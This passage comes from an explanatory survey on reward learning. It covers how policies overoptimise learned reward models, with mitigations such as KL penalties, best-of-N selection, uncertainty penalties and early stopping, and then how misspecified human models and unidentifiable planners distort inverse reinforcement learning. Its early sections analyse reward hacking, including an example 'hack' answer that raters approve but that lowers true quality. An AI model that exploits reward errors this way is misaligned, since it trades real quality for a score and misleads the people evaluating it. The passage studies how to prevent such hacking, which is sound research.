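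They also tested the tails of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed. A direct search for high-scoring token sequences found only modest scores on extremely improbable texts. A policy that produced the best of these texts 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02, at a divergence of 13. These results are reassuring about the two models, but light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. The results also may not apply to much larger reward models or to rewards from other sources, such as profits.

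### Choosing the best of N answers

A developer can also leave the chatbot unchanged, draw N answers from it and show the user the one with the highest learned reward. This limits the shift in distribution directly, because no answer can become more than N times as frequent as before. The KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.8 for N = 16.

A short argument bounds the loss. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward on answers drawn from the reference policy. Choosing by the learned reward instead of the true one costs at most twice the largest error among the N answers, and that largest error averages at most √N · e. The expected loss relative to a perfect judge of the same N answers is therefore at most

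2 √N · e.

The error e is an average over the reference policy's own answers, so a developer can estimate it by having people score a random sample, without knowing the error on answers the chatbot rarely gives. But the bound is loose. With e = 0.05 and N = 16, it allows a loss of 0.4, when the true reward may only range from 0 to 1.

It also becomes weaker as N grows, as it should, because choosing from more answers can lower true quality. In Gans's example, choosing the best of 4 answers raises true acceptance from 0.743 to 0.84. With 19 answers, acceptance falls just below its starting value, and with 100 it is 0.47, because the hack almost always appears among the candidates. Kwa and colleagues study a similar method that accepts only answers whose learned reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, average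 quality returns to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit.

### Penalties for uncertainty

The guarantee for pessimistic estimation requires the confidence set to contain the true reward. The theorems ensure this by assuming that the behavioural model is correct.

The spurious feature in Gans's example shows what happens otherwise. Suppose people rate answers drawn from the untrained chatbot, their individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the developer lowers each answer's score by some number of standard errors. With 1,000 ratings, about 20 concern the hack, and subtracting a quarter of a standard error is enough to rank the good answer first. With a million ratings, the developer must subtract more than seven standard errors. A developer who always subtracts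 two would therefore avoid the hack with 1,000 ratings but choose it with a million. More ratings reduce the uncertainty but not the error in the learned reward, because the raters approved of the spurious feature.

### Stopping before the true return can fall

Karwowski and colleagues replace the confidence set with a bound θ on the angle between the learned and true rewards, once the parts that don't affect the ranking of policies have dropped out. This angle is itself a STARC distance. As training proceeds, the policy's occupancy measure moves through the solid described earlier. Suppose its next step makes an angle φ with the learned reward. A true reward up to θ away can make an angle of up to φ + θ with the step, so the step can lower the true return only if φ + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ. The designer can compute cos φ from how fast the learned return is rising,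 which gives the rule: stop at the first step from π_i to π_{i+1} for which

( Ĵ(π_{i+1}) − Ĵ(π_i) ) / ‖η_{i+1} − η_i‖ < sin θ · ‖R̂‖,

where Ĵ is the learned return, η_i is the occupancy measure of π_i, and ‖R̂‖ is the length of the learned reward after the same parts have dropped out.

Suppose training on Gans's three answers follows the direction in which the learned reward rises fastest. It first removes the mediocre answers, with φ = 0, and then shifts from good answers to the hack, moving at an angle of 83.4° to the learned reward. A designer who thinks the learned reward may be more than 6.6° off therefore stops at the turn, when 69% of answers are good and 31% are the hack. True acceptance there is 0.743, the same as at the start, because the true reward is at a right angle to the learned one. Stopping there prevents the fall to 0.4, but a KL penalty with λ = 0.035 would have reached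 0.86. Choosing that λ requires knowing the true acceptabilities.

As long as θ is a valid bound, the true return never falls before the stopping point. If the gains in learned return also diminish along the path, no other policy on the path has a better worst case over the possible true rewards. But stopping early can forgo large gains when the true return would have kept rising. In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every fall but gave up between 10% and 44% of the true return on average, depending on the environment.

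They also give an objective for searching all policies instead of a single path:

maximise Ĵ(π) − tan θ · ‖R̂‖ · ‖η⊥‖,

where η⊥ is the part of the occupancy measure at right angles to the learned reward. A policy loses points for behaviour that the learned reward doesn't measure, because a true reward within the angle θ might penalise it. This is pessimism again, with an angle in place of a confidence set.

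### Where an error bound could come from

The stopping rule and the uncertainty penalty both take an error bound as an input, and their guarantees no longer hold if that bound is too small. If the stopping rule's θ is too small, training may do as much damage as it would without the rule. A KL penalty and best-of-N selection run without a bound, but a developer needs one to know which λ or N is safe. Knowing the average error on ordinary answers is enough for best-of-N, but the KL penalty requires knowing something about the largest errors, including those on answers too rare to appear in a test.

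Karwowski and colleagues suggest deriving θ from the learning algorithm and the amount of data. This is possible when a theorem bounds the error of every entry in the reward. In the two-state world, if each entry is within 0.09 of the truth, the angle is at most about 16°. The bounds for comparisons are less helpful because they bound only the average error over the dataset. The hack makes up 2% of the data, so its error could be 7 times the root-mean-square error. The error on an answer that appears once in a million samples could be 1,000 times as large as the root-mean-square error.

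They also suggest measuring the distance directly, using experts who can judge the true reward at some cost. Sampling noise makes this difficult in large environments. Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance for a simulated robot arm by sampling. Two rewards that differed only by shaping, and so had a true distance of 0, had an estimated distance of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, which corresponds to an angle of 53°. Because the noise pushed the estimates up, a stopping rule that used them would halt training far too early, although they still put the test rewards in the expected order.

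## What if the assumed model of the demonstrator is wrong?

Error bounds for learned rewards usually assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator's reward produces her behaviour, but nobody has an exact model of this for a person. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) observe that human demonstrations differ from data generated by the standard models. They therefore ask which mistakes in the model still let the learner recover a usable reward.

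### Which mistakes a model tolerates

If a learner assumes model f but the demonstrator follows g, the learner converges to some reward R' with f(R') = g(R*), where R* is the true reward. Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if every such R' is equivalent to R*. Their weaker standard of equivalence requires the same optimal policies, and their stronger one requires the same ranking of all policies. The definition also requires that f would lead to an equivalent reward if the demonstrator did follow it, and that g never produces behaviour that is impossible under f.

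Their main tool is a lemma. The model f tolerates a different model g exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R,

where t is a change of reward that preserves equivalence. A tolerated demonstrator thus acts as the model predicts for somebody with an equivalent reward. If g has this form, then f(R') = f(t(R*)), so R' is equivalent to t(R*) and therefore to R*. Conversely, if f tolerates g, let t(R) be any reward for which f predicts the behaviour g(R). Tolerance means that this reward is equivalent to R. To find every demonstrator that a model tolerates, one can therefore list the harmless changes of reward and apply the model to each result.

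A problem with one state and three actions is enough to show the consequences. Every morning a woman chooses coffee, tea or water, whose true rewards to her are 2, 1 and 0. The learner assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, which means she would choose them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The table gives four ways she might actually behave.

| Real frequencies of coffee, tea and water | Rewards the learner infers | Right best drink? | Right ranking of all policies? |
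|---|---|---|---|
| 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% (β is really 2) | 4, 2, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 1.8, 1.1, 0 | Yes | No |
| 50%, 20%, 30% | 0.5, −0.4, 0 | Yes | No |
| 40%, 45%, 15% | 1.0, 1.1, 0 | No | No |

In the second row, the learner ranks the drinks correctly but misranks some policies. A policy that serves coffee 55% of the time and water otherwise is worth 1.1 under the true reward, more than tea, but the learner values it at 0.99 and tea at 1.1.

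Skalse and Abate prove that this pattern is general. The Boltzmann-rational model gives the right optimal policies if and only if, in every state, the demonstrator takes each action with positive probability and her most frequent actions are exactly the optimal ones. How often she takes each of the other actions doesn't otherwise matter. The model gives the right ranking of all policies if and only if she is Boltzmann-rational, though the learner may have the wrong value of β. Her β may depend on her reward, but it has to be the same in every state, so the ranking can be wrong if she concentrates on glassware and is careless with plates.

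A wrong β is harmless because it only changes the scale of the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate give a reason to expect the same of other noisy models. A continuous model's predictions must approach those for a zero reward as the reward shrinks. If scale did not affect the predictions, every reward would therefore lead to the same predictions as a zero reward, and the model would be useless.

The optimality model is not robust to any mistake about the demonstrator. It uses only which actions the demonstrator takes, and two rewards have the same optimal policies exactly when they make the same actions optimal. A harmless change of reward therefore does not change the predicted behaviour, so the lemma does not allow for a different demonstrator. If the woman drinks water one morning in a hundred, this model implies that she likes it as much as coffee.

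The MCE model gives the right ranking if and only if the sole mistake is the weight α. For optimal policies, Skalse and Abate found no simple condition on behaviour, and they place the MCE model's robustness between that of the other two models. The MCE model can fail even when the most frequent action is the best one. Suppose the owner of the glasses is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and the accident penalty is only 8. Rushing at the table is then worth 8.2 and care is worth 8, so she rushes 55% of the time. A learner that assumes MCE behaviour with α = 1 attributes part of this to her wish to avoid a second step at which she might slip. It infers that rushing is worth only 7.8 and that care is better.

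### Nearly right predictions

These conditions either hold or fail, but a designer would like to know whether a small mistake in the assumed model causes only a small error in the learned reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore relaxes equivalence to a STARC distance of at most ε, which limits how differently the two rewards rank policies.

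Suppose the demonstrator's policy always lies within a small distance δ of the policy the model predicts. Skalse and Abate prove that the learned reward is then always within ε of the true one if and only if the model maps any two rewards more than ε apart to policies more than δ apart. They also prove that no continuous model meets this condition for any ε below 1 and any positive δ, so the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models, which are both continuous, fail it. The result matters even when the model is correct, because a finite record only approximates the demonstrator's policy.

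People with opposite preferences behave almost identically when little is at stake. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1, choosing between coffee and tea, picks coffee 50.25% of the time if coffee is worth 0.01 more and 49.75% of the time if tea is. An error of half a percentage point in this probability therefore reverses the inferred ranking, giving a STARC distance of 1.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that rewards this close to zero may be unlikely, but show that requiring the reward function to have a minimum size doesn't help. If coffee is worth 100.01 and tea 100, both rewards are large, but she still picks coffee the same 50.25% of the time. Requiring a minimum difference between the two rewards would help. If one drink is better by at least 1, she picks it at least 73% of the time, so an error of less than 23 percentage points cannot make the worse drink look better.

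The choice of distance also makes this result look more alarming than it is. A robot that serves tea instead of coffee loses 0.01 of reward per cup, but the STARC distance is 1 because it measures the loss relative to the range of possible returns, which is also tiny here.

### A wrong discount rate

The discount rate is harder to dismiss, since nobody observes it directly and Skalse and Abate note that published estimates for people vary widely. Suppose the owner of the glasses is impatient and discounts at 0.6. Care at the table is then worth 6 to her and rushing 7, so with β = 1 she rushes 73% of the time. A learner that assumes a rate of 0.8 infers from her choices that rushing is worth 1 more to her than care. If it is given that success is worth 10, it calculates that care is worth 8 and rushing 9, which implies that an accident at the table carries no penalty for her.

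A smaller mistake does less harm in this example. If she discounts at 0.79, the same learner infers a penalty of 19 instead of 20. But nearly correct rates aren't guaranteed to give similar rankings, according to a 2024 theorem by Skalse and Abate, who had presumed in 2023 that such rates generally would. The theorem applies to any model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including all three standard ones, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. However small the error in the assumed rate, there is some true reward for which the learner infers a reward at a STARC distance of at least 0.5, which is about the distance between two rewards picked at random.

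The proof uses large rewards that nearly cancel. Suppose taking care requires a padded crate. The owner pays 160 for it at the first step and receives 200 at the second, however she handles the remaining glasses. At a discount rate of 0.8, the careful route is worth −160 + 0.8 × 210 = 8, as before. At 0.79 it is worth 5.9. An owner who discounts at 0.79 therefore rushes 75% of the time, and a learner that assumes 0.8 infers that rushing is better by 1.1. Yet under her true reward, care is better by 1 at the learner's rate of 0.8.

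Whether the robot does harm depends on whether its owner endorses her impatience. The theorem compares both rewards at the same discount rate. A robot that plans with the rate the learner assumed, in the same environment, takes the action that a Boltzmann-rational owner takes most often. The robot is right to rush if the owner who discounts at 0.6 is content to be impatient, but if she regrets rushing afterwards, it has learned her lapse as a preference. In a house where 15% of rushes end in an accident, rushing is wrong in both cases, because it is worth 5.5 and care is worth 6 even to an impatient owner. The robot still rushes there because its learned reward gives accidents no penalty.

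### Wrong beliefs about the environment

Skalse and Abate prove the same result for the transition dynamics. If S'-redistribution leaves a model's predictions unchanged, an arbitrarily small error in the dynamics can lead the learner to infer a reward at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one. The error may be the learner's or the demonstrator's. Suppose the owner thinks she has an accident in 5% of rushes, when the true figure is 10%. She values rushing at 8.5 and rushes 62% of the time. A learner that assumes she knows the true figure infers a penalty of 5, and a robot trained on that penalty rushes and loses 1 on average.

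Skalse and Abate also describe a grid on which every move may slip. An agent that tries to go right moves straight right or along one of the two rightward diagonals, each with probability 1/3. One reward function could assign 1 to each of these three moves. Another could assign −1 to moving straight right and 2 to each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both functions reverse the signs for leftward moves, they are equivalent on the slippery grid. Without slipping, the first rewards going right, while the second rewards going left.

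### A tiny bias and a large error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion before these quantitative results, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They assume that a list of parameters θ describes the reward and that the learner estimates θ by maximum likelihood. They measure reward error by the squared distance between the estimated and true parameters, and model error by the KL divergence between the person's action probabilities and the predicted ones.

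The first result is a negative theorem for tasks with continuous actions. For any dataset, any assumed model and any ε > 0, there is a demonstrator whose divergence from the model is below ε in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error in the learner's estimate of the true parameters is more than half of the largest possible. The recorded actions are also the most likely ones for this demonstrator.

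In their example, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ (1 − a)^(1−θ). She should prefer low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if θ is near 1. The dataset contains a single choice, say 0.999, so a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that θ is near 1. But if her θ is below 0.001, she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number within a tiny interval around 0.999. If the interval is a trillionth wide, she still picks a number in it only about six times in 10,000, and her divergence from the model is about 0.01. Her true θ can therefore be close to 0.

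This construction depends on choosing the person's quirk to fit the dataset. A long record of the same person would consist almost entirely of other numbers, mostly low ones, so the learner would correct its estimate. Hong and colleagues themselves consider the case unlikely in practice.

### When the error stays proportionate

Their positive theorem averages over the datasets that the person might produce. It requires both her real policy and the assumed model to be strongly log-concave in θ. This means that, for every state and action, the logarithm of the action's probability curves downwards as θ changes, with a curvature of at least c > 0. Then

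E ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL(π* ‖ π̃) ],

where θ̃ is the estimate, θ* the true parameters, π* the person's policy and π̃ the model's prediction for the true reward. The average on the right runs over the states she visits, so the model may be wrong about situations that never arise.

The proof resembles the one for maximum likelihood with comparisons. The true parameters fit best under the person's real policy, and the estimate fits best under the assumed model. Because of the curvature, replacing either optimum with the other worsens the fit at least in proportion to the squared distance between them. Adding the two inequalities bounds that squared distance in terms of the average difference between the two models' log-probabilities, which the divergence bounds.

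Hong and colleagues explain log-concavity as the requirement that an action which has become less attractive as a parameter rises must not become attractive again. They give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where going up from the centre is optimal when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The condition is also very hard to satisfy when the reward has many parameters. In a single choice between two options whose rewards are weighted sums of features, the log-probability curves along only one direction in the space of weights, so the condition fails when two or more weights are unknown. But the proof uses only the average curvature over the data, so sufficiently varied data could make up for this.

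For particular biases, they bound the divergence itself. If the person's beliefs about transition probabilities are off by at most Δ in total for each state and action, the divergence is at most 2|A| R_max Δ/(1−γ)², where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. For a wrong discount rate, the bound is 2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1−γ̃)(1−γ*)), where γ* is the person's rate and γ̃ is the assumed one. These bounds are linear but loose. For an owner of the glasses who believes the accident rate is 11% instead of 10%, the first bound is 40. If she behaves as the MCE model with α = 1 predicts, the actual divergence at the table is about 0.01.

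### Simulated biases and ten human pilots

Hong and colleagues tested whether reward error shrinks with model error. They began with three grids of 8 by 4 cells, in which the agent could walk past lava to a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. 30% of its moves went in an unintended direction. The learner had to infer only the value of the goal, from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated the chance of an unintended move or discounted the future too heavily. Under both biases, the error in the reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the assumed model and the demonstrator, and small divergences gave small errors.

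The second task was Lunar Lander, a game in which a pilot steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, with 32 candidates, and each dataset contained 10,000 observations. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways, and others had not finished training. The results followed the same pattern.

For the human test, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a simplified version and trained a policy to imitate their pooled play. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the learner models of the pilot that mixed the imitation policy with a near-optimal one in different proportions. The closer the mixture came to the imitation policy, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

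This evidence is encouraging, but it supports only a narrow claim. Every experiment had a single unknown number, and the human test improved the model by mixing in the policy that generated the data. A psychologist refining a model of human piloting can't move it directly toward the truth in this way, and may correct one bias while leaving another that had been offsetting it.

### When irrationality helps

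A biased demonstrator can be more informative than a rational one if the learner knows the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight departures from rational planning, including random noise, optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated fear of losses. Their first test used 20 random environments with 10 states and 64 candidate rewards. The learner had the correct model of the demonstrator and computed the exact probability of each reward from up to 30 steps of behaviour. For seven of the eight biases, at some strength, the learner assigned a higher probability to the true reward than it did when watching a rational demonstrator. The exception was a bias modelled on prospect theory, in which people weigh losses and gains differently.

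A driving simulation in which a car has to merge into traffic shows why. The driver's reward puts one of four weights on speed and related goals. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, so the learner gained almost nothing from watching it (0.004 nats, the natural unit of information). A driver who plans only three steps ahead swerves off the road to overtake if the weight on speed is high enough, and merges otherwise. Watching this driver gave the learner 0.696 nats, about as much as ruling out two of the four rewards.

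But a learner that mistakes a bias for Boltzmann noise can do worse than one that ignores the data. Chan and colleagues found this in the random environments and in the driving task. Suppose the impatient owner of the glasses rushes in seven of ten choices at the table. The true accident penalty is 20, and the learner initially considers penalties of 20 and 5 equally likely. Its conclusion depends heavily on the discount rate it assumes.

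| Assumed discount rate | Probability given to the true penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.6 (correct) | 90% |
| 0.65 | 74% |
| 0.8 | 2% |
| No inference | 50% |

The second row matches another of their findings. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. This also held when the demonstrator looked a fixed number of steps ahead and the learner assumed she discounted too heavily, or the reverse.

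### Which rewards the designer can rule out

The pessimistic and hopeful theorems are compatible partly because they measure error differently. Suppose a person is slightly biased towards tea and chooses as if coffee were worth 0.02 less than it is. If coffee is worth 0.01 more than tea, a Boltzmann learner infers that it is worth 0.01 less, a parameter error of 0.02. If the drinks' values can differ by at most 2, c is about 0.1 and the bound of Hong and colleagues allows an error of 0.03. The same error is the worst possible by Skalse and Abate's standard, because the learner has reversed the ranking. If coffee is instead worth 1 more than tea, the learner infers 0.98, and the result is good by both standards.

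The discount-rate and dynamics theorems raise a deeper disagreement about whether a single reward fits the data best. Potential shaping and S'-redistribution change the reward without changing the predicted behaviour, so the likelihood is flat in those directions. Hong and colleagues exclude such directions by assuming that a single parameter value fits best and that the likelihood curves everywhere. Skalse and Abate object that more than one reward fits the data in most real problems. The assumption was reasonable in the experiments with grids and landers because only one number in the reward was unknown. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's own 2023 paper, where the proof for the discount rate no longer applies if only one transition is rewarded.

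Which of the two views applies therefore depends on which rewards the designer can rule out in advance. For the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models, small mistakes become harmless again if there is a cap on the size of individual rewards and a minimum on how much the choice of policy matters to the demonstrator. By continuity, a sufficiently small error in the policy, the discount rate or the dynamics then gives a small STARC distance in the environment where she acted. For example, capping rewards at 20 in size rules out the padded crate, and mistaking 0.79 for 0.8 then shifts the inferred accident penalty by only 1.

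The restriction on the true reward can also be probabilistic. Suppose the true reward lies in a restricted set with probability 1 − δ, the learner always picks a reward from that set when one fits, and the model is robust within the set. Then the result is good with probability at least 1 − δ. But this guarantee relies on the true reward being in the set, and the demonstrations may not reveal when it isn't. For example, an owner who really does rent the crate and discounts at 0.79 rushes 75% of the time at the table. So does an owner without a crate who discounts at 0.8 and slightly enjoys an accident there, with a reward of 1 instead of a penalty of 20.

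## Can the reward and the model of the human be learned together?

A learner cannot recover both a person's reward and a model of her from her behaviour alone, however much of it the learner sees. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and also argue that a preference for simple explanations does not help. The result matters if every hand-written model of a person is wrong somewhere, because learning the model along with the reward is an obvious alternative.

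### One owner, four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is her planner, a function that turns rewards into policies and contains all her skill and biases. A pair fits her policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows π and the environment exactly, so it can't learn anything more by watching her.

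Suppose someone rushes when clearing their glasses from a table, but would take care if half of them were already put away. Each row pairs a reward with a model of the human, and all four pairs produce this behaviour. The last two columns show what a robot does if it maximises that row's reward at a discount factor of 0.8, and what its policy is worth if the first row is true.

| Planner | Reward for success | Reward for an accident | Robot's policy | True return |
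|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient: maximises return, discounting at 0.6 | 10 | −20 | Always takes care | 8 |
| Rational: maximises return, discounting at 0.8 | 10 | −5 | Rushes at the table | 7 |
| Perverse: minimises return, discounting at 0.6 | −10 | 20 | Takes care once, then rushes | 5.6 |
| Fixed: ignores the reward and outputs her behaviour | 0 | 0 | Anything | 5.6 to 8 |

Any other reward could replace the zeros in the last row, because the fixed planner ignores the reward. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, and this argument is the entire proof.

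When the behavioural model is known, watching the owner in a second environment can reduce the ambiguity. It may not help when the model must be learned too, because minimising −R is the same as maximising R, so the impatient owner and her perverse twin act identically in every house. If the robot can't tell which of the two rewards is real, it will lose at least 1.2 under one of them whatever it does, which is half of the largest possible loss of 2.4. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that every policy has at least half the maximal regret under some reward.

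### Does the simplest explanation win?

When many hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann formalise this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length K of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair in a given programming language. They prove that for every pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour,

K(fixed planner, zero reward) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

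where c is a constant that depends on the language. To see why, take the shortest program for any pair that fits. Add instructions that run the planner on the reward, record the resulting behaviour, and output a planner that always behaves this way together with a reward of zero. The extra instructions are short, and their length doesn't depend on how complicated the person is. A similar argument covers a greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever she does. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward is also cheap, so a sensible pair and its perverse twin have comparable complexity.

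A fixed planner can calculate her behaviour instead of storing an enormous table of what she does in every situation. The program simulates an impatient person who dislikes accidents, then labels the result as a routine with no purpose. It still contains the sensible explanation, but no longer identifies it as her reward.

However, a pair within c bits of the shortest program can still be much less likely than a sensible pair. Suppose the extra instructions take 20 bits and the sensible pair is the shortest of all. A learner that halves a pair's prior probability for each extra bit would consider the sensible pair about a million times more likely than the fixed routine. No observation would change these odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour. The pessimistic conclusion therefore also requires sensible pairs to be well above the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture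 that they are, but support this only with qualitative arguments.

Their main argument is that a sensible pair must specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. People disagree about this across and within cultures, and some participants in an experiment by Slovic and Tversky (1974) changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument. The owner behaves the same whether she rushes because of a lapse or because she really likes speed, so a verdict on which it is adds information that her behaviour doesn't contain. Thirty independent yes-or-no verdicts would add about 30 bits, more than the 20 for the fixed routine.

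The choice of complexity measure is also open to dispute. In a suitably contrived language, the sensible pair could have a name one symbol long. The theorem therefore requires a "reasonable" language, one in which the extra instructions are short, and there is no agreed definition of reasonableness. Armstrong and Mindermann also answer several proposals for a different measure:

- **Counting running time.** This doesn't exclude the fixed planner, which runs about as fast as any program that computes her behaviour.
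- **Limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward alone.** The fixed planner has the simplest possible reward, and the greedy planner is itself very simple.
- **Requiring the two to be about equally complex.** This excludes both pairs, but one can combine them, using the fixed planner in some states and the greedy one in the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to expect a sensible pair to be simpler than such a mixture, though they don't prove that it isn't.

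Skalse and Abate limit these results to a learner that infers the reward and the behavioural model at the same time, from a single stream of data, with a bias towards joint simplicity. The results do not apply to a learner that has another source of information.

### Learning biases from tasks with known rewards

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This doesn't exclude the perverse twin, so they add one of two further assumptions. The first is that the learner knows the person's reward in some of the tasks. It trains a neural network to predict her policy from the map and the reward, then freezes the network and searches for the rewards that best explain her behaviour in the remaining tasks. The second is that she is close to optimal. In this case, the learner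 trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit her behaviour.

They tested both methods on random grids of 14 by 14 cells with seven rewarded or penalised squares. The simulated demonstrators were an optimal agent, two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two that overestimated or underestimated the chance that a move would work. Each had a noiseless and a Boltzmann-noisy version. The learner had 8,000 demonstrated policies, and in the first method it knew the reward for 7,000 of them. The score is the true reward that an optimal planner earned by following the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The table averages the scores separately over the six noiseless and the six noisy demonstrators.

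| Method | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal person | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann-rational person | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network that starts near optimality, then learns | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| The same network without that start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planner that assumes a near-optimal person | 96 | 48 | 72 |

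Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural network's errors outweigh the benefit of learning the biases. Their results support this for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner did best even when the demonstrator was biased. With noisy demonstrators, however, the exact planner did far worse than either learned planner. Learning helped most with noisy hyperbolic discounters, for whom learning with known rewards scored 99%, compared with 76% for assuming Boltzmann noise. For the other noisy demonstrators, it did about as well as assuming Boltzmann noise. Learning a systematic bias therefore helped in only a few cases.

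The network without a near-optimal start illustrates the impossibility theorem. It earned almost no reward but predicted behaviour better than the network with one, so accurate predictions are poor evidence that a learned reward is right. In new grids with the same rewards and different walls, it predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the other network.

It would be hard to repeat this experiment with real people. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can observe a real person's reward. An experimenter who wants to check the inferred reward must first find the true one, and that already requires assumptions about the person's biases.

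### Writing down the biases

Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman take a more restrictive approach in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). They specify in advance which biases a person might have, including false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, and use Bayesian inference to estimate that person's biases and preferences together.

Hyperbolic discounting shows how this can work. A common form values a reward r after d days at r/(1 + kd). With k = 0.2, $110 in 31 days is worth 15.3 now and $100 in 30 days is worth 14.3, so the person prefers to wait for the larger sum. After 30 days, $100 at once is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 91.7, so she now prefers the $100. An exponential discounter with stable preferences would never switch like this. A learner that assumes her taste for money hasn't changed can therefore detect the bias from the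 switch.

The list of biases may omit the one that matters. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting to need two weeks, and still misses it because she underestimated the work. A learner that models mistakes only as hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing.

A designer can instead assume that mistakes fade with practice. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a person who is still learning the task. They assume either that her average regret goes to zero or that her policy converges to a Boltzmann-rational one. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring her reward and show that other guarantees are impossible. Habits that she never corrects would violate the assumption that mistakes fade.

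### Separating beliefs from preferences

Economists who study sequences of choices also have to infer what people believe about the consequences of their actions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work and explain that choices alone do not identify rewards, beliefs and the discount factor together. With ten states and two actions, for example, the person's policy consists of ten independent probabilities, which are too few to determine a model that can have 20 rewards, 180 independent beliefs about transitions and a discount factor.

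The usual remedy is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true frequencies, and often to fix the discount factor in advance. The analyst then restricts the rewards, for example with an anchor action in each state. Rawat and Rust point out that IRL methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without estimating the dynamics, also implicitly assume rational expectations.

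An exclusion restriction can replace the assumption about the discount factor. It requires something that changes a person's prospects but not her rewards. Rawat and Rust credit Abbring and Daljord (2020) with showing that certain restrictions on rewards identify the discount factor under rational expectations.

In the glasses example, the number of careful steps can play this role. If the careful route takes k steps and the accident penalty is P, an owner with discount factor γ switches from rushing to care when the accident rate exceeds

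x_k = 10 (1 − γ^(k−1)) / (10 + P).

With two steps, the impatient and the rational owner in the first table both switch at 13.3%, so observing them on different floors would never tell them apart. With three steps, the impatient owner switches at 21.3% and the rational one at 24%. The ratio of the three-step to the two-step switching point, x₃/x₂, equals 1 + γ, so the learner can calculate the discount factor γ and then the penalty.

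But this calculation works only if the owner knows the accident rates. Suppose she thinks rushing is half as dangerous as it is, and her true penalty is 50. She then makes the same choices as a well-informed owner with a penalty of 20, at every accident rate and for any number of steps, because (10 + 50)/2 = 10 + 20. Asking her how often she thinks rushing causes an accident would distinguish her from the well-informed owner, provided she acts on the belief she states.

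An analyst who knows the reward can instead infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe how Anderson and colleagues (2025) did this for professional tennis, assuming that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the analyst can then infer from a server's choices of serve direction how the server thinks direction affects the chance of winning. Anderson and colleagues attribute suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. Their approach resembles the first method of Shah and colleagues, but it studies real people and uses a reward that is unusually easy to justify.

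Rawat and Rust find little work on inferring the rewards of people who do not optimise fully, or on telling whether their mistakes come from poor planning or false beliefs. They report that models estimated on the control group of a field experiment have accurately predicted how the treatment group behaved. This is good evidence that such models can forecast choices, but a model with the opposite reward and a planner that acts against it would have made the same forecasts.

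### Choices that reflect the reward

A designer can recover a person's reward by knowing how the person's choices reflect it in some situations, provided that those situations cover everything the robot needs to know and that the person has the same reward elsewhere. In other situations, the person's planner can be anything.

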